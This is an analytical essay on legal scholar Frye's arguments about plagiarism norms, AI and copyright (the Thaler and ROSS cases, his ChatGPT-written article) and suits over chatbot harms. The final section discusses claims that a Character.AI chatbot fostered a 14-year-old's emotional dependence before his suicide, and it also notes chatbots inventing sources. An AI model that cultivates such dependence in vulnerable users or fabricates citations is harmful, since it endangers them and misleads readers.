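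Frye replied to Lemley and Ouellette in *Aspirational Attribution* on 20 February 2026. He agreed that plagiarism should not be a legal offence, and said his only disappointment was that they had cited his work instead of plagiarising it. He then applied Lemley's old charge of relying on faith to Lemley himself, writing that he and Ouellette believed compulsory attribution leads to more scholarship but offered no evidence for it.

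They did have a plausible mechanism, which is that scholars like being cited. Frye answers that scholars also like money, yet nobody concludes that they write for the copyright. He thinks their other incentives, such as tenure, are much stronger, because a scholar can't know whether anyone will cite her or whether others will notice if they do. This is a good reason to doubt that citations alone keep people writing, but it doesn't show that plagiarism norms make no difference, since tenure depends partly on credit.

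Lemley and Ouellette had objected that Frye had no evidence that the norms fail. "Guilty as charged", he replied, but he left the burden of proof with the norms' defenders, who have had 2,000 years to meet it. Neither side has the evidence to settle the matter. Such evidence may be hard to find however long the norms have existed, because almost every scholar works under some version of them and there is no obvious comparison group.

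Frye also objects to tracing the sources of AI text. A language model generates words from statistical patterns in a huge body of writing, and the user often can't tell which earlier work an idea came from, or whether there was one. The user could search for each phrase, but Frye asks what the point would be when any reader could do the same. He adds that AI models are "machines for reproducing conventional wisdom", so if one produces an idea, we should assume that nobody owns it.

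Frye is probably right that nobody could credit every source of an AI text. But a narrower rule would be workable, requiring only a reasonable search for earlier work on the main ideas, which careful scholars do anyway. Leaving the search to readers also wastes time. If 100 readers each spend ten minutes looking for a source, they spend nearly 17 hours on something the author might have done in one. Frye could answer that most articles don't have 100 interested readers, so the author's hour may be wasted. By his own test, then, whether an author should do the search depends on the work and its audience.

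The point about conventional wisdom is weaker. A year earlier, he and Boyd had written that AI might produce novel ideas, which lawyers and professors could claim as their own. The historian's explanation in the example above was not conventional wisdom either, and it doesn't become conventional wisdom when a chatbot repeats it.

Frye also gives too little weight to what readers get from a citation. He says it helps them by telling them who owns an idea, but it also lets them check whether a claim is true. Such checking matters more when the text came from a system that can invent its sources, and he and Boyd insist on it when the reader is a judge.

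Frye still proposes voluntary attribution instead: "Let us attribute out of love, not obligation." He had made a similar case on the technology site Techdirt, when the activist Christopher Rufo was accusing academics of plagiarism. Frye advised the academics to defend themselves by telling scholars to cite only when it helps readers.

Frye also thinks voluntary attribution would be fairer. In Techdirt's *Plagiarism Is Fine*, he argued that the present rules produce a "Matthew effect", in which famous authors get the credit and disadvantaged ones get ignored. He cites a 1968 article by the sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term, as evidence that citation practices favour established scholars. But voluntary attribution could make this worse. Scholars would still have good reasons to cite powerful colleagues who might help their careers, but they would no longer have to cite an unknown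 graduate student, and Frye offers no evidence that they would choose to.

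## What does he say about AI, copyright and regulation?

In spring 2023, the US Copyright Office invited people to speak about AI at a series of "listening sessions". Frye told the Office that everyone was asking the wrong questions. They wanted to know whether copyright protects what AI generates, and whether training an AI model on copyrighted works infringes copyright. He thought the answer to both was obviously no.

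Copyright protects only works that people create, a rule lawyers call the human authorship requirement. Frye said that in training, AI algorithms do not copy works but "merely catalog rhetorical conventions", which nobody owns. Techdirt's *How About Using AI To Determine Whether Or Not Something Is Creative* quotes these remarks at length, mainly because he went on to suggest using AI to decide which human works deserve copyright.

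### Using AI to find banality

A work needs some creativity to qualify for copyright, but courts have struggled to define it. Frye argued that AI is "uncreative by design", since it exists to give people the conventional response they expect. It should therefore be good at recognising convention in other people's work. If an AI system classified a text as banal, its author would get no copyright. In his view, the public would lose nothing, because there is no point in protecting banalities.

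A Techdirt reader sketched how such a test might work. A language model can compress a text by storing only what it fails to predict, so the compressed size measures how surprising the text is. The reader multiplied the number of people (about 10^10) by the length of a copyright (also about 10^10, presumably in seconds) and a safety factor of 10, then squared the result to allow for a match between any two authors. That gives 10^42 possible coincidences, or roughly 140 bits. A text with fewer bits than that would get no copyright, because two people might write it by accident. The reader put the limit at about 150 characters of text or nine notes of music.

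The reader offered this only as a way to rule works out, and it could not do much more, because thirty letters typed at random contain about 141 bits and nobody would call them creative. The result also depends on what the model was trained on, so a famous novel would be entirely predictable to a model that had memorised it.

Another reader objected that AI judgements of this kind are unreliable, and asked how confident a system should be before someone loses a legal right. Frye replied in the comments that intellectual property law already has to deal with errors in both directions, and that it should lean towards denying copyright because "regulatory monopolies are a dangerous thing". He described the proposal as both trolling and serious, and said AI might be quite good at detecting novelty, if not creativity.

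His incentive test gives a better reason to doubt it. A dull reference book can be very useful and take years to compile, and its author may need copyright more than a poet does. Denying protection to predictable writing would exclude some of the marginal authors he thinks copyright is for.

### Registering an article by ChatGPT

That autumn, Frye tested the human authorship requirement on an article of his own, *Apologia Pro Plagio Suo*. He explains in his introduction that on 28 October 2023 he asked ChatGPT 3.5 for a law review article criticising the copyright lawsuits against generative AI companies. The result did not look much like one. He then outlined a conventional article on whether training or using a generative model infringes copyright, and wrote a prompt for each entry. Most of the prompts needed some revision. He joined the resulting texts unchanged and added a title, section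 headings and footnotes. The title means "a defence of his plagiarism" and alludes to the book in which Cardinal Newman defended his conversion to Catholicism.

On 31 October Frye applied to register the article, excluding its footnotes. He told the Copyright Office that ChatGPT had generated the text and that he had assembled it. He used the Office's "Single" application, which is for one work by one author who owns all of it. He chose this form because the Office does not accept AI systems as authors, which left him as the only possible author.

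About a month later the Office refused. The examiner said the article was not a "single" work, because AI had generated parts of it. Frye replies in the introduction that this can't be right, because he is the article's author, if it has one at all, and he had claimed only what he added. He adds that every writer uses facts and ideas that nobody can own, and the Office still lets them use the form. He did not pursue the matter, because he found it "funnier to preserve an example of the Copyright Office making a mistake".

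The examiner's reason is hard to reconcile with the Copyright Office's own position that a machine can't be an author, since AI text then can't give a work a second author. But the Office's March 2023 guidance, which Frye cites, told people claiming their own part of an AI-assisted work to use the longer Standard application. The Office refused his application over the choice of form and never decided whether his headings and arrangement were creative enough to protect. They may not have been, since he had deliberately followed a conventional outline.

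Frye wrote only the introduction to the article, which takes up the first few pages of the version published in the *Journal of the Copyright Society*. ChatGPT generated everything from Part I onwards except the headings and notes, so ChatGPT's statements about copyright there are not Frye's own, and neither are its answers in the earlier interview. The two parts differ clearly in style. The generated text begins with algorithms that "dance through the binary ballet of information", while Frye calls the generated text "remarkable only in its mediocrity" and adds that plenty of law review articles are mediocre too.

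In the introduction, Frye concludes more broadly that AI has shown that most of what we call creative isn't. The experiment supports this only weakly, because he asked an early chatbot to fill in a conventional outline one piece at a time and rewrote his prompts until the answers suited the genre. That method would probably produce a conventional article whatever the limits of human or machine creativity.

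### Thaler and the human author

Frye claimed only his own additions, but the computer scientist Stephen Thaler made a much bolder claim. In November 2018 he applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture generated by his AI system, the Creativity Machine, naming the machine as the sole author and himself as the owner. In *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, Bomboy (2026) describes what happened next. The Copyright Office refused the application in August 2019 because the picture had no human author. A federal judge upheld the refusal in 2023, and so did an appeals court in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal and gave no reasons. That leaves the appeals court's decision in place but does not mean the justices endorsed it.

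Both sides relied on an 1884 case about a photograph of Oscar Wilde. A company that had copied the photograph argued that it had no author because a machine had made it. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the picture came from the photographer's ideas. The Copyright Office takes the ruling to mean that an author must be a person. Thaler's lawyer, Ryan Abbott, warned that the appeals court's reading could leave photographs without copyright protection. Judge Patricia Millett had already rejected a similar worry in her opinion for the appeals court. She wrote that people can still copyright works they make with AI, as long as the author is the person who used the AI and not the machine.

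She did not have to decide how much the person must contribute. That was the main concern of a group of professors, including Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid and Lawrence Lessig, who filed an amicus (non-party) brief supporting Thaler. IPWatchdog's *Professors Press SCOTUS to Affirm Copyright Protection for AI-Created Works* reports that they called the Copyright Office's guidelines unworkable, citing an applicant whose 600 or more prompts had not been enough. They also said that denying copyright would discourage investment and hurt small businesses and disabled artists, such as an image designer who used AI to keep working after a stroke. The government's lawyers replied that the human authorship requirement does not stop anyone from protecting work made with AI, and that Thaler's case raised only the question of whether a machine can be an author.

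Frye wrote a brief too, but published it in the *Maryland Law Review* instead of filing it. Its title is *Amicus Brief Superficially in Support of Thaler's Petition for Certiorari*, with "Which I Guess I'm Not Going to File Now" in brackets. A petition for certiorari is a request for the Supreme Court to hear a case. "Superficially" fits what Frye told the Copyright Office in 2023, when he took it as settled that only people can be authors.

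The professors argued from incentives, so Frye's test applies directly to their argument. They reported that AI makes some design and technical work 30 to 40% more efficient, but if a picture takes less work to make, its maker needs less of a reward. Someone who gets a usable image in two minutes would almost certainly have made it without copyright, while someone who spends weeks on 600 prompts might not have. The test supports refusing Thaler, who disclaimed any traditional human authorship, but it gives the Office less reason to refuse the person who used 600 prompts.

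### Copying works to train AI

At the listening session, Frye denied that AI algorithms copy works. His denial left out the copying a company has to do to build a dataset before it can train a model. He acknowledged this copying in November 2026, in Tulane Law School's *Is Training an AI Model Infringing?*, and defended it as fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without the copyright holder's permission.

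To decide whether a use is fair, courts consider its purpose, the kind of work copied, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. A use with a new purpose is "transformative" and more likely to be fair. Frye argues that training analyses patterns that run across many works, which copyright does not cover, and that fair use should keep copyright from blocking technologies that benefit the public. He gives the example of the video recorder, which copyright owners objected to because people could use it to infringe, but which the Supreme Court allowed because it also had other uses. The comparison is imperfect, because the manufacturer only sold the machine and its customers did the recording, while AI companies make the copies themselves.

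He had already taken part in the first AI training case to reach a US appeals court, though he argued mostly about another issue. Editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service, write headnotes that summarise the points of law in judicial opinions, and sort them by topic under the Key Number System. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, trained an AI search tool on memos containing legal questions and answers. Thomson Reuters said the questions copied its headnotes. The tool's users saw only judicial opinions, which are in the public domain.

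In 2023, Judge Stephanos Bibas, sitting in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, left most of the case to a jury. He changed his mind in February 2025 and ruled largely for Thomson Reuters. He held that its editors' choices about what to highlight and how to classify it were creative enough for copyright protection. He also held that ROSS's use was not fair because it had built a substitute for Westlaw. He then let ROSS appeal before any trial.

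In *Amicus brief in support of ROSS Intelligence* (2025), Jess Miers, who teaches law at the University of Akron, Frye, and Mateusz Blaszczyk, who was at the University of Michigan, asked the appeals court to reverse the summary judgment against ROSS. They called AI training one of copyright's "difficult and important questions" but thought this was the wrong case for deciding it, according to IPWatchdog's *Amici Back AI Company's Third Circuit Appeal of Summary Judgment* (2025). They argued that copyright doesn't protect Thomson Reuters' headnotes, because they state facts about what courts decided, or its Key Number System, because that dates from 1909 and its copyright expired long ago.

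They also distinguished pretraining, in which a developer fits a model to an enormous body of text, from fine-tuning, in which the developer adjusts the model with a smaller set of chosen examples. They said ROSS had done fine-tuning, with material that legal experts wrote for it. LawNext's *No One Can Own the Law* (2025) quotes their comparison of this work with "what lawyers do when preparing briefs like this one", which suggests that if the work infringed copyright, much ordinary legal research might too.

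The argument about facts is strongest for headnotes that repeat a court's words almost exactly, and harder to apply to the rest. It is a fact that a court excused a tenant from paying rent, but an editor still chooses how to explain why, and two editors might do it quite differently. Miers, Frye and Blaszczyk answered this well by saying that somebody should check each headnote before calling its use infringement.

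The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS on 29 September 2026, exactly a year after the date on the professors' brief. According to Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), the three judges held that headnotes are copyrightable, which defeated the professors' main argument, and also rejected the fair use defence. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* quotes the court's description in its headline. The professors had also wanted the judges to treat the case as more about headnotes than AI, but they expected ROSS to win on that basis.

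Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Authors Alliance, which had filed its own brief for ROSS, thinks the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to a form of words when there are very few ways to express the idea. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, treats the decision as a warning to companies such as OpenAI in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The warning is fair, but ROSS's tool did not generate text, and it competed directly with the service whose headnotes it had used. In 2025 two trial judges, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, found that training generative models was highly transformative. ROSS has since asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the appeal (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*).

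The next big test is in New York, where a federal court is considering the combined copyright cases against OpenAI, including one by *The New York Times*. Frye filed an amicus brief there in autumn 2026. In *Majority of 'In Re: OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation' Amicus Briefs*, Harfield (2026) counted 52 amicus briefs, most of them supporting the copyright owners. LawNext counted ten in the first round of the ROSS appeal, all supporting ROSS.

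The ROSS brief addresses "dilution", an issue that matters much more for generative AI. Some copyright owners argue that AI harms them by filling the market with competing works, even if none of those works copies theirs. Miers, Frye and Blaszczyk answered that a work that does not infringe cannot become infringing because it sells well. This is persuasive as an account of what copyright protects, since a novelist has never been able to sue someone for writing a better novel.

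But Frye also asks what leaves the public better off, and that is less clear. If cheap AI novels cut the income of authors who write only for the money, some will stop writing, and the public will lose their books but gain the AI novels. Nobody knows which are worth more, and Frye would again put the burden of proof on the copyright owners.

### Regulation and chatbot harms

Frye has written two articles on AI and regulation, *Robot Regulators* (2025), in the *SMU Science and Technology Law Review*, and *Artificial Regulation* (2026). Two policy groups also list him on their websites, but neither says he holds a position there. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that promotes new technology, has a short biography from September 2025, and the International Center for Law & Economics has a more recent one that describes him as a Tulane professor. The foundation also filed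 a brief for ROSS, *Amicus Brief in Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, but Hwang, Roland and Levine (2025) wrote it, and Frye had no part in it.

In March 2026, Frye and three other legal scholars, Kevin Frazier, Michael Goodyear and Jess Miers, published *Human Problems* on Techdirt. They discuss Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando who died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot to which he had become romantically attached. His mother sued the developer, Character Technologies, calling the chatbot "defective" and "inherently dangerous" and accusing the company of deliberately making her son dependent on it. Other families have brought similar suits against Character Technologies and OpenAI.

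The four scholars think such suits blame technology for human problems, and they compare them with earlier alarms over comic books, heavy metal and video games. They write that suicide has many causes and that Setzer had shown several known signs of risk, including anxiety, depression and social withdrawal. There was also a gun in the home. They would focus on mental health care, restricting access to lethal means, and economic support for families, and they are wary of remedies such as mandatory age checks.

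Their legal argument is about causation. To win a negligence case, a family must show that the harm would not have happened without the company's conduct, and that the two are connected closely enough for the law to count it, which lawyers call proximate cause. The scholars accept that a family might sometimes show the first, but they think most will fail on the second because so many other things contribute to a suicide.

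This is a real obstacle, but it doesn't rule out liability, because a harm can have more than one legal cause. If a car with faulty brakes crashes on an icy road, the ice does not excuse the manufacturer. The families argue that the company built a product that encourages emotional dependence, let children use it, and could have foreseen that some of them would be vulnerable. The scholars count it in the company's favour that the system had cut off earlier conversations in which Setzer raised suicide, but this also suggests that the company knew of the danger.

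The comparison with older media is weaker still. A comic book does not reply to its reader, and other users write most of the posts on social media, but Character.AI's own model generated the replies Setzer received. The scholars also hope that chatbots could identify and help teenagers at risk. If a chatbot's design can reduce the risk of suicide, a bad design could presumably increase it.

In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims by Setzer's mother go ahead, without deciding whether the chatbot had caused his death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, two months before the Techdirt article appeared, so no jury will decide whether it did.
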